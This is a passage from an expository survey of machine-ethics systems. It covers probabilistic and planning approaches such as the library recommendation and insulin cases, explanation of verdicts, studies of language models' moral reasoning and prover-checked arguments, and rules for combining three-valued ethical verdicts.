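- Was a₂ more likely than a₁ to violate it?

A utilitarian asks whether b₁ turned out better than b₂ and whether a₁ had the higher expected utility. The second question protects the unlucky coin-tosser. It also avoids a fixed threshold for duties, because it compares the risk of one action with that of another.

A branch is acceptable if no other branch counts against it. An action is permissible if all its branches are acceptable. If no action meets this standard, the permissible action is the one whose acceptable branches have the highest total probability.

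### Should the library recommend the book?

A student logs on to a university's autonomous library the night before a test. The library's records show that every other student on the course has borrowed the same book. The library could recommend the book, but this would use the other students' data without their consent, and they might feel cheated if they found out.

If the library recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student reads it. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, and there is a 0.05 chance that the others find out. Multiplying these gives the probabilities of eight branches:

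| After a recommendation | Others don't find out | Others find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the book and passes | 0.399 | 0.021 |
| Reads the book and fails | 0.171 | 0.009 |
| Doesn't read it and passes | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| Doesn't read it and fails | 0.266 | 0.014 |

The student's chance of passing is therefore 0.54 with a recommendation. If the library ignores the book, there are only two branches, passing (0.3) and failing (0.7). Kolker and colleagues ran the program with five sets of values:

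| What matters | Expected utility: recommend | Expected utility: ignore | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |
| Others finding out matters immeasurably more than passing | no common scale | no common scale | ignore |
| Passing (+1), and a rule against misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | ignore |

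In the first three rows, the program chooses the action with the higher expected utility. This always happens when there is only one utilitarian scale, because the action with the highest expected utility can be defended against every complaint, while any action with a lower expected utility can't be defended in at least one branch. So hypothetical retrospection gives a plain utilitarian a different explanation for the same choice.

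It makes a difference when goods don't share a scale or when a duty is involved. But the utility classes have the same weakness as the ONERA model's ranking of fields. In the fourth row, a one-in-a-million chance of the others finding out would outweigh the student's result. Kolker and colleagues admit that a higher class takes priority however unlikely the outcome, so a tiny chance of a holiday would justify giving up a lifetime's supply of apples.

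In the last row, recommending the book always breaks the rule about data, so none of its branches is acceptable. Ignoring the book is acceptable if the student passes anyway, but raises a utilitarian complaint if the student fails. Since neither action is acceptable in every branch, the fallback applies and selects ignoring the book, which scores 0.3 against 0 for recommending it. Kolker and colleagues call this a moral dilemma. However, their pseudocode cancels complaints that run in opposite directions between the same two branches, so it would classify ignoring the book as fully acceptable and would not report a dilemma to an operator.

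The fallback is based on how likely a justified complaint is, not how serious it would be. Suppose a murderer asks where somebody is hiding, and the truth gives the victim a 1% chance of survival while a lie is certain to save them. If we count both the victim's life and a duty not to lie, lying scores 0 because it breaks the duty in every outcome. Telling the truth scores 0.01 because nobody can complain if the victim survives. The program would therefore tell the murderer the truth. To avoid this, a designer needs some way to rank the theories.

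### Planning several steps ahead

The library example involves a single choice, but most robots have to follow a plan. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) judge whole plans by ranked values that can refer to time, such as "never do anything dangerous". In their example, a person is blocking a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near an operating theatre.

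The robot's most important value is to avoid danger, followed by not annoying anybody. A setting called its degree of morality determines where its desire to arrive without delay ranks. Normally this desire ranks last, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, the designers can rank it above not annoying anybody, and the robot then sounds the horn, except near the theatre.

Comparing two given plans in this system is quick, but finding out whether any plan satisfies all the values is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that this second problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Even recognising a dilemma can therefore take too long. Grandi and colleagues also assume that the result of every action is certain.

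Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, drop that assumption and extend hypothetical retrospection to sequences of actions. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to various new states with known probabilities. A solution is a policy, which says what to do in each state at each time. They add a set of moral theories, some of which may rank above others. The algorithm has two stages:

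- It searches the states that the agent could reach, works backwards from later times to earlier ones, and calculates how well each policy should do by each theory. It discards any policy that another one beats on some theory and at least equals on the rest.
- It lists every possible history of each remaining policy and compares them with the same two questions as before. If a higher-ranked theory prefers a policy, it blocks complaints against that policy from lower-ranked theories.

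The algorithm then chooses the policy with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is the probability of ending in a history with a justified complaint, added up over the theories. If the best policy's non-acceptability is above 0, this indicates a moral dilemma.

The test case is an old problem about a diabetic called Hal, who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it. His next delivery is 200 minutes away, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. If he sets out for Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being caught. Once Carla has lost her insulin, she has a 0.1 chance of dying every ten minutes. Hal can leave her money, and a large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost.

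| Theories, by rank | Policy | Expected utility for Hal | Expected utility for Carla | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's equal | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla's first | wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal's first | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Both equal, with a ban on stealing | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal's and a ban on uncompensated stealing, then Carla's | steal, leave a large sum | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

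Kolker and colleagues say that stealing matches intuition when the two lives rank equally, because Hal is in greater danger. They suggest that the 0.109 comes from histories in which he steals the insulin and dies anyway. Their definitions seem to rule this out, because a complaint on Hal's behalf requires a policy that gives him better prospects than stealing does, and no such policy exists. The complaints must therefore come from histories in which Carla dies.

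Adding the ban on stealing raises the figure by 0.128, which should be the probability that Hal manages to steal the insulin at all. So he apparently succeeds in about 13 cases out of 100, and Carla dies in about 11 of these. The policy mostly exchanges her life for his, which makes it much less intuitive. (The last row fits this reading if all three theories rank equally. Hal's money fails to cover the cost in 30% of thefts, which adds 0.038 to the original 0.109.)

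The planner can also handle ordinary goals and costs. This requires a budget, because an agent managing a company's investments might otherwise give to charity until the company went bankrupt. With a cost limit and only Carla's welfare to consider, the planner found a compromise that reduced her expected loss to 0.77 while still pursuing the insulin.

Each run took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, but the problem was tiny, with 286 combinations of state and time. The search had to examine at least 84% of them. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

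### What probability does to "undetermined"

An agent that doesn't know how an action will turn out may have to return "undetermined" unless it has probabilities, which usually let it choose by weighting each possible outcome by its likelihood. The library program and the insulin planner always recommend something. The operator can recognise trouble from a low probability that the best action will be defensible afterwards, such as the library's 0.3.

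This is more informative than a question mark, but only if the probabilities are good. In the library's third test, the decision depends on a difference of 0.01. The program also accepts estimates in words, using a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent on which "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. Suppose this is our only estimate of the chance that the other students find out. At 2%, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.44, compared with 0.30 for ignoring it. At 12%, recommending it has an expected utility of −0.06. The better choice changes within the range, so the program should return "undetermined" and ask for a better estimate. If the others finding out counted as only −1, recommending the book would have the higher expected utility across the whole range, and the vague estimate wouldn't affect the decision.

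Exact ties and missing values also remain, because an agent cannot work out from probabilities how to rank a city against a thousand lives. Drechsler and Plump want a program to report when its ethical model cannot separate two actions, because an arbitrary tie-breaker would give "a false impression of ethical certainty".

Verification carries this risk too. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) presents a model checker that finds an agent's best policy in an uncertain environment, then tests whether the policy meets an obligation. If several policies tie for best, a tie-breaking rule picks one. The checker might then report that a delivery robot ought to keep to the pavement, even though an equally good policy would send it along the road. The paper mentions a stricter version that confirms an obligation only if every best policy meets it. If only some do,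 the checker could return "undetermined".

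## Explaining a verdict: from failed conditions to language models checked by a prover

An operator who reads a verdict, including "undetermined", will usually want to know why. A judgement function reaches its verdict by checking conditions, so most of the explanation is already available. A program only has to report which conditions the decision met, which it failed, and which facts were responsible.

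### From failed conditions to reasons

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute an explanation of a verdict. Suppose a robot's plan has three actions, and the last two are bad in themselves. A simple deontological principle permits only plans without bad actions, so it forbids this one. The program finds the smallest sets of facts that would each be enough for this verdict, then keeps those that are true of the plan. These are the sufficient reasons, here {second action bad} and {third action bad}. To work out what would have to change, the program picks at least one fact from every sufficient reason, using as few facts as it can. Here it needs both facts, because replacing one bad action would leave the other.

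The same method works for the ONERA model. Under double effect, there are two sufficient reasons against pushing the man off the footbridge:

- Pushing is bad in itself.
- The man's death is negative, the survival of the five is positive, and his death leads to their survival.

The push becomes acceptable only if we remove both. The second reason combines three facts, so denying any one of them removes it. A program that followed the method mechanically might therefore suggest that we stop counting the man's death as bad. It might also suggest that we stop counting the five survivals as good, but then the push would fail the proportionality rule (under the each-for-one criterion), which it now passes. So the program should run the judgement again after each proposed change, and it should keep changes in the world apart from changes in the agent's values. The explanation could then be:

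Pushing the man is unacceptable under the doctrine of double effect. It passes the proportionality rule because one death is proportional to saving five people. It fails the other two rules because the designer labelled pushing as bad and the man's death is a means of saving the five. If something else were going to stop the trolley, his death would no longer be a means, but pushing him would still be unacceptable because of the label.

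Doing nothing fails only the proportionality rule. If there were one person on the track instead of five, it would become acceptable.

People often want to know why a machine chose one option over another. Krarup and colleagues take an example from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired jewel thief plans a heist with his care robot to win a woman's affection. He might ask why they are planning a heist rather than buying her flowers. To answer, the program adds his suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint, finds a plan that satisfies it, and compares it with the original plan under each ethical principle.

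For the trolley at the switch, this comparison shows that the principles disagree. "Do no harm" forbids any plan that causes a bad outcome, so it forbids pulling the lever but permits refraining, since the five were already going to die. Utilitarianism permits pulling the lever and forbids refraining, and the deontological principle permits both. In a user study, Krarup and colleagues found that explanations of a single plan and comparisons between plans both helped people understand a robot's moral reasoning, and that comparisons worked better in some circumstances.

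### Explaining "undetermined"

When the verdict is "undetermined", the operator needs to know what is missing. In the drone dilemma, the consequentialist framework leaves both decisions undetermined if the designer has not ranked humans against goods. An explanation could be:

Neither decision is better than the other under the consequentialist framework. Intercepting the missile keeps the humans safe, while pursuing the goal destroys the launcher and protects the drone and the factory. The framework can't compare these outcomes because it doesn't rank humans against goods. If humans rank higher, intercepting is acceptable and pursuing the goal is unacceptable, and if goods rank higher, the verdicts are reversed.

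The program can produce the last two sentences by trying each ranking in turn. If every ranking gave the same verdict, it would not need to ask for a ranking. When there is one person on each track, no ranking is missing, and the program should report that the two outcomes are equally bad.

### Explaining the calculation and justifying the values

*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) includes a plan that is impermissible because it involves a lie. The program gives "Bad(lying)" as the sufficient and necessary reason. This accurately describes the calculation but doesn't explain why lying is bad. The program cannot explain this because a person entered that value.

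Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, propose a richer kind of explanation that has the same limit. They imagine a hospital robot that serves up to three patients. When a patient calls, the robot can answer or recharge its battery. Patients can't say what they want when they call, because they might always claim the highest priority. The robot has only the probability of each possible task, from fetching water to resuscitation.

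The robot decides by building a graph of arguments in three steps:

1. For each task the patient might need, and each moral principle that applies to it, the robot builds an argument for the options that the principle permits. The argument's strength is the probability of the task multiplied by the importance of the principle.
2. It adds up the strengths of the arguments for each option.
3. It adds each option's expected utility for the robot's ordinary goals, then chooses the option with the highest total.

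Suppose the robot's battery is low, and there is a 0.1 chance that the patient needs resuscitating and a 0.9 chance that the patient wants water. One principle, with importance 100, requires the robot to answer urgent calls. Another, with importance 5, requires it to recharge if the call is minor and answering would leave it stranded.

| Option | Strength of moral arguments | Expected utility | Total |
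|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Recharge | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 |

The robot answers the call and stores the graph, so anyone can later trace the decision. The graph contains all the material for an explanation, but Baum and colleagues leave open how to turn it into a useful one.

If the designer had given the first principle an importance of 50, answering would total 6 and the robot would recharge. Its graph would explain that decision just as accurately, even if the patient died. Neither graph shows whether 50 or 100 is the right number. Baum and colleagues say that the robot's behaviour would always be "justifiable", which seems too strong. They assume that somebody has chosen ethically justified principles, so the robot's behaviour is at most as justifiable as those principles and their weights.

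The explanation is still useful to a critic, because it shows which input to dispute. Bonnemains and colleagues argue similarly of their own model that formalisation helps to locate subjectivity but does not remove it. Somebody who objects to the verdict on the push can dispute the label "bad", the claim that the death is a means, or the definition of the rules. Evidence about trolleys could help with only the second of these disagreements.

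Baum and colleagues also consider a machine whose decisions come from a black box, such as a learned model. One might be able to construct an argument graph after the decision, but the graph could be a rationalisation that doesn't reflect how the machine decided. They leave this problem for future research, and it is now the main one with moral explanations from language models.

### Fluent explanations without a formal model

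A language model can produce a persuasive moral explanation without anybody writing down a principle. Researchers have often tested such models by checking whether their verdicts match people's, but matching verdicts can rest on different reasons. In the footbridge case, for instance, consequentialism rejects doing nothing because pushing would be better, while double effect rejects it because the harm is disproportionate. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares verdicts and reasons separately. In that study, people who judge an everyday action wrong also choose one or more of ten grounds, such as harm, veracity and gratitude.

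Other researchers compare a model's reasons with its own choices. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem, an overloaded lifeboat and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. They asked for a direct answer, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to respond as a moral philosopher. Another language model then classified each of the more than 600 responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

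| Kohlberg stage | Models' responses | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5–6 | 86% | about 20% |

Prompt type made no significant difference, and even the smallest model averaged above stage 5. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the underlying development.

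The stages alone are weak evidence for that. A model has no childhood, so there is no particular reason for it to pass through the stages as people do. The researchers also point out a possible circularity, because training rewards the kind of language Kohlberg's highest stages describe. A model that reaches the same stage on every dilemma may also simply be applying its principles consistently.

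A mismatch between reasons and choices would be more serious. Across all the models, the two were fairly closely associated (Cramér's V was 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons from stages 5 and 6 for choices that Kasat and colleagues associated with stages 3 and 4. I treat this finding cautiously too, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not choices. Two people may both refuse to steal, one out of fear of prison and the other out of respect for everybody's rights. A better test would check whether the choice follows from the stated reasons.

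Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, come closer to this by testing whether a model contradicts itself. They wrote four scenarios and asked about each in nine ways, three designed to elicit deontological reasoning, three utilitarian reasoning and three virtue ethics. In one scenario, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. One deontological version stresses that the lie breaks a universal duty, while another stresses that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person.

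Three small models, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, answered all 36 prompts. Google's Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which can express what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then compared each model's answers in pairs, within the same scenario and ethical theory. These are the numbers of conflicting pairs, each out of nine:

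| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a woman with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Funding large or small library branches | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Funding children's palliative care or a screening clinic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The paper's abstract gives contradiction rates of up to 78%, a figure that comes from the seven out of nine in the first row. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) conflicted.

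Even that figure depends on the translation. In the library scenario, one answer from Llama described funding the smaller branches as a "morally correct decision", and another said that favouring the busy branches could be justifiable from a utilitarian perspective. These answers conflict because the translation turned "morally correct" into "obligatory". If the phrase means "permitted", both can be true. In Nokhiz and colleagues' dementia example, the choice depends on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. These answers are compatible, but the paper counts them as a conflict.

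Language models also seem to know a lot about moral problems. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should contain, as professional philosophers had already done. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists. When the same models simply discussed the dilemmas, they scored only 68% to 72% against the philosophers' lists, so open-ended answers seem to understate what a model knows.

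Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its lists covered 86% of the philosophers' content in Zhu and Lazar's study, but 10 of its 36 pairs of answers conflicted in the study by Nokhiz and colleagues. Even if some of those conflicts come from the translation, listing the right considerations is easier than combining them into a consistent argument. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method cannot test whether an answer is logically valid, or whether a model reaches its judgements for the right reasons.

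### Having a prover check the argument

A theorem prover can test validity. For double effect, the proof was the verdict, but people had written the premises. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, let a language model write them. Their system starts with premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how one leads to the other, all in ordinary English. It then follows four steps:

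1. The language model translates everything into a chosen logic and sketches a proof.
2. The system checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict each other.
3. A prover called Isabelle/HOL tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If it fails, the system sends the failed step back to the language model, which revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

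The choice of logic affects what the prover can derive. In ordinary first-order logic, "you ought to" is a predicate like any other, so the model has to add rules about duties as extra premises. Deontic logics have such rules built in. The simplest one tested, called KD, has an operator O for "obligatory" and defines "permitted" as "not obligatory not to":

Pφ := ¬O¬φ

Oφ → Pφ

The second line means that whatever is obligatory is permitted. It also means that obligations never conflict, which is a substantial moral assumption. In the footbridge case, both pushing and not pushing are unacceptable under the ONERA version of double effect. If we translate "unacceptable" as "forbidden", these two verdicts contradict each other in KD, and the second step would reject them.

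The other two deontic logics, DDLE and DDL_CJ, have conditional obligations. O(ψ/φ) means that ψ is obligatory if φ holds. These logics can therefore represent what somebody ought to do after breaking a duty, such as apologising for a lie. DDL_CJ also distinguishes what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen now that somebody has broken a duty.

In one test case, a patient severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The other premises are that we should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that we ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, a refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but this patient is not competent, so the refusal doesn't count and the reason to treat remains.

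This sounds complete, but the prover could not get from "a reason to treat remains" to "we ought to treat". Working in DDL_CJ, GPT-4o added that when a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence. In symbols, this is roughly:

O(treat / refusal not autonomous)

The conclusion follows from this and the fact that the refusal was not autonomous. None of the other three logics produced a proof for this case.

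Farjami and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, on 103 cases, of which 47 were about bioethics. The table gives the share of cases in which the prover accepted the original explanation or a revision of it:

| Logic | All cases, DeepSeek-V1 | All cases, GPT-4o | Bioethics, DeepSeek-V1 | Bioethics, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 43% | 40% | 15% | 13% |
| KD | 77% | 78% | 68% | 77% |
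| DDLE | 60% | 51% | 53% | 38% |
| DDL_CJ | 61% | 75% | 66% | 83% |

First-order logic did best on the ten common-sense cases, scoring 80% to 90%, so no single logic was best for everything. Successful runs took between 50 and 109 seconds on average, which is probably fast enough for a hospital ethics adviser but not for a robot in an emergency.

When a run succeeds, the conclusion follows from the premises as the model translated them. This improves on fluent prose, which can hide a missing step like the one in the patient's case.

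A proof cannot show that the translation is faithful. The second step catches malformed formulas, which were more common with DDLE and DDL_CJ than with the other two logics, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. If a model translates "morally correct" as "obligatory", the resulting proof can be valid but concern a different claim from the original.

The premises may also be wrong, including those the model adds to complete the proof. Suppose the feverish patient had refused this treatment in writing a month earlier, while lucid. The refusal made during the fever is still not autonomous, so the added rule still requires treatment, although many people would think the earlier refusal should decide the matter. The system also keeps the conclusion fixed while it revises the explanation, so it might find equally valid support for the opposite conclusion. Farjami and colleagues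 say they take no position on how anyone should judge the cases. A cautious hospital could run the system on both conclusions and show its staff the premises each proof needed.

Finally, a valid argument may have nothing to do with how a model reached its decision. If a care robot's language model decides to treat the patient and then produces a proof, it might have made the same decision without the proof's premises. One could test this by changing the case so that the patient is lucid and seeing whether the decision changes. A stricter design would let the robot act only on conclusions that the prover derives from premises fixed in advance. The proof would then be the basis of the decision, as the failed conditions are in the ONERA model, but somebody would have to choose and defend those premises before the robot was put into use.

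## What the cases share and where formal ethics stops

The formal models differ in how they represent causes, whether they include intentions and which verdicts they can return. In all of them, people supply most or all of the values.

| Model | What represents causation | Does it include intention? | Who supplies the values? | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONERA model | the designer's statements that one fact leads to another | no, it assumes the agent never wants harm | the designer, through labels and rankings | acceptable, unacceptable, undetermined |
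| HERA | equations and a but-for test | yes, the designer lists the aims of each action | the designer, through utilities (the robot can partly learn them from praise) | permitted, forbidden, not applicable |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program | axioms about events and a deletion test | yes, the program derives it from beliefs and duties | the designer, through utilities and duties | complies or does not comply |
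| Icard et al.'s program for lies | rules of cause and effect, applied to beliefs and to the world | no | the designer, through maxims, exceptions and utilities | permitted, forbidden |
| Kolker and colleagues' library | possible courses of events, with probabilities | no | the designer, through utility classes and forbidden states | a recommended action and how likely it is to be defensible |

Two models can give different verdicts even when they apply the same principle. The first three models all permit moving the switch under double effect, but they differ on doing nothing. Doing nothing is unacceptable in the ONERA model and "not applicable" in HERA, and it gets no verdict in the third program, which covers only acts. So an operator needs to know both the model and the principle behind a verdict.

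### Why a program may have no verdict

A third verdict is useful only if everyone knows what it means. The same problem arises in three-valued logics, which add a third value to true and false. In *On Three-Valued Modal Logics*, Wang, Song and Tojo (2022) stress that this value needs an interpretation. In one of their logics it means that the agent must not do something, which is a prohibition rather than an undetermined verdict.

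In the models here, a missing or undetermined verdict has had five different causes:

| Cause | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equally good | one person on each track | choose either |
| The agent cannot rank the options | a historic city or a thousand lives | ask a person |
| A fact is missing | how likely the other students are to find out about the library's recommendation | look for more information |
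| The principle does not cover the option | refraining, in HERA | use another principle |
| The program has found no proof | a search that ran out of time | allow more time or add a premise |

When options tie, the machine should choose freely between them, because an operator with the same information could do no better and asking would only cause a delay. However, two options may tie only because the designer left out a fact that would separate them. If a hospital robot faced repeated ties and always chose the nearest ward, patients in the furthest one would always wait longest, so it should choose at random.

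More facts won't help an agent that cannot rank its options. In Sen's example, Ashraf already knows what each attack would destroy. A person might not be able to rank the options either, but somebody will have to answer for the loss, and a person can. If nobody is available, Sen's view suggests that the machine may take either option.

Missing facts are worth looking for if they could change the verdict and would arrive in time. If they couldn't change it, the program should give the verdict straight away. A failed search for a proof is harder to deal with, because nobody knows whether searching longer would find one. A robot that has to act at once could choose an option it has already proved acceptable, if there is one.

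Asking a person also takes time. At the switch, five people would die before the operator finished reading the question. Some researchers think a machine should not act on its own when people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral choice, as the debate about active and passive euthanasia shows. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the machine does if no answer comes.

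A program could tell the five causes apart by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, which Wang and colleagues observe can pick out any value from a finite list. It could ask whether the principle fails to cover the option, whether the search is unfinished, whether any fact is missing and whether the options are equal. If all four answers are no, the cause is a gap in the ranking.

### Combining the frameworks

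Even when every framework reaches a verdict, the machine still has to choose. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that one framework is not enough for an ethical decision, and suggest future work on voting, game theory or multi-criteria decision methods. Neither of their papers defines "and", "or" or "not" for the three verdicts, so any rule for combining them is an addition to the model.

The simplest rule is to count acceptances. For the drone, this gave two different results depending on the aggregation criterion. Moving the switch gets three acceptances against one, and on the footbridge the two decisions tie with one each.

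Counting votes treats the frameworks as independent, but they overlap. The first rule of double effect is the deontological test, so any decision labelled "bad" loses two of its three possible votes at once. The designer's choice of label can also decide the outcome, since pushing the man would win by two votes to one if it were labelled neutral.

Counting also treats "undetermined" as a rejection. If the designer has not ranked humans against goods and uses each-for-one, the consequentialist framework accepts neither decision, and pursuing the launcher wins by two to one. The drone would then let the missile hit the shed because the designer had left that ranking unspecified.

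A stricter rule accepts a decision only if all the frameworks do. To apply it when some verdicts are undetermined, we can borrow "and" from the strong three-valued logic of the mathematician Stephen Kleene:

| and | ⊤ | ? | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **⊤** | ⊤ | ? | ⊥ |
| **?** | ? | ? | ⊥ |
| **⊥** | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

The idea is that an unknown part matters only if it could change the result. One rejection is enough to reject the whole, so "? and ⊥" is ⊥ however the question mark turns out. But "? and ⊤" remains open. For the drone, with humans and goods unranked and each-for-one, the verdicts of the consequentialist, deontological and double effect frameworks combine as follows (∧ means "and"):

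Intercept the missile: ? ∧ ⊤ ∧ ⊥ = ⊥

Pursue the goal: ? ∧ ⊤ ∧ ⊤ = ?

The only decision still open is to pursue the goal, which harms the civilians. This is acceptable if the operator ranks goods above humans. If the operator ranks humans above goods, it is unacceptable, and the drone has no acceptable option. An operator who puts people first therefore can't save them under this rule, because double effect has already ruled out the interception.

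Kleene also described a weak version, which Wang and colleagues use, where one undetermined part makes the whole undetermined. Both of the drone's decisions would then be "?". This hides that the interception is definitely unacceptable under one framework, so the strong version seems better for reporting to an operator. As with voting, a program should leave out "not applicable" verdicts before it combines the rest.

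### Putting the principles in order

A designer could also rank the principles themselves. Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier designed an agent that works this way as part of the ETHICAA project. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, describe four steps:

1. The agent forms beliefs about the situation and desires about what to achieve.
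2. It works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. It uses moral values and rules to find the moral actions. For example, a rule may make it good to be generous to the poor.
4. It tests the actions against each ethical principle and chooses by the order of the principles.

Each principle returns only ⊤ or ⊥. In one example, a host is hiding somebody from a killer, who threatens to kill the host too unless he cooperates. The host has two moral rules, to prevent murder and not to lie, and he also wants to avoid trouble with the killer.

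| Host's answer | Double effect | Breaks no moral rule | Serves some moral rule or desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊤ |
| Lie | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊤ |
| Refuse to answer | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |

The principles are in order of importance from left to right. Telling the truth and refusing both pass the first, so the agent compares them on the second and chooses to refuse. Boissier and colleagues do not explain why telling the killer the truth passes double effect. The example is also easy, since refusing passes all three principles and the agent would choose it under any sensible rule.

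Their program for Robin Hood is a better test, because none of his possible actions is both moral and something he wants to do. Giving money to Paul, the only poor person, is moral, but Robin Hood doesn't want to do it. He does want to steal from Prince John and to court Marian, and his rules don't classify either as immoral. He ranks duty above desire, so he gives Paul the money. If he ranked desire first, courting Marian would tie with stealing from Prince John and stealing from another man, Peter.

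We can apply the same method to the ONERA verdicts, moving on to the next framework whenever two decisions tie. The table compares all three rules, with the results for the two decisions in the order given:

| Case | Acceptances | Strong Kleene "and" | Frameworks in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: move it / do nothing | 3–1 | ⊤ / ⊥ | move it |
| Footbridge: push / do nothing | 1–1 | ⊥ / ⊥ | push if consequentialist ranks above deontological, otherwise do nothing |
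| Drone, humans above goods, one-for-each: intercept / pursue | 2–1 | ⊥ / ⊥ | intercept |
| Drone, humans above goods, each-for-one: intercept / pursue | 2–2 | ⊥ / ⊥ | intercept if consequentialist ranks above double effect, otherwise pursue |
| Drone, fields unranked, one-for-each: intercept / pursue | 1–1 | ⊥ / ⊥ | no choice |
| Drone, fields unranked, each-for-one: intercept / pursue | 1–2 | ⊥ / ? | pursue |

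Ranking the ethical frameworks usually produces a choice, but in the two hardest cases the choice depends entirely on the ranking. Someone who can't decide whether to push the man probably can't rank the frameworks either. Bonnemains and colleagues also object that Cointe and colleagues do not explain in detail how the agent determines whether an action is right or moral, and that they leave out the causal links between events.

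The comparison suggests that a machine could act without asking when the rules agree. Every rule favours moving the switch, so the designer's choice of rule hardly matters in that case. In the footbridge case the result depends on the rule, so the machine should show its operator each rule's verdict, because the combined verdict alone would hide the disagreement.

### What the designer decides

A common objection to all these models is that the designer decides the result by choosing the facts, values and orders. Bonnemains and colleagues agree that the designer's influence is extensive. Even facts that come from sensors depend on people, who select and calibrate the sensors and decide how to interpret the data. People also tend to collect data for a purpose, and may notice mainly what fits it. Whether a fact counts as positive may depend on what a society accepts.

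Their reply that a formal model helps to locate these judgements holds for what the designer writes down, but is much weaker for what the designer leaves out. The drone model omits the workers in the factory, and nothing in it shows that they could have been included. A critic has to think of them independently, as when reading an argument in ordinary prose.

It can even be unclear which ethical theory a program uses. For their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist classify each system by its theory. After several rounds, the three still could not agree on four papers. When Tolmeijer and colleagues sent the classifications to the systems' builders, 12 of the 18 who replied suggested changes or further references, though most of the changes were minor.

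### Noticing a dilemma

Bonnemains and colleagues' model does not detect dilemmas, but they think some of their concepts might help a machine do so. One possible test would classify a situation as a dilemma if no decision is acceptable under all the frameworks. It would identify the footbridge and drone cases as dilemmas but miss the switch case, because moving the switch is acceptable under all three frameworks.

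Boissier and colleagues define a dilemma differently, as a choice where an ethical principle cannot indicate the best option. A program can easily check this by counting the options left after applying the principle. But this definition counts a choice between two equally good cups of tea as a dilemma, and it excludes the footbridge case under the consequentialist framework, where pushing is clearly the better option.

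Like ETHICAA's later definition, both tests fail if the machine misses a harm, such as the danger to the civilians near the shed. Noticing such harms might be the hardest part in practice, because the machine has to recognise which things around it matter morally before it can apply any of the theories.

### Situations that nobody wrote down

Brophy (2025) argues in *Black Box Deployed* that systems with fixed rules are too rigid to handle the context and unusual cases of real moral problems. One of his examples is MedEthEx, the medical adviser. He grants that such a system is transparent and its recommendations traceable, but only within the area its designers planned for.

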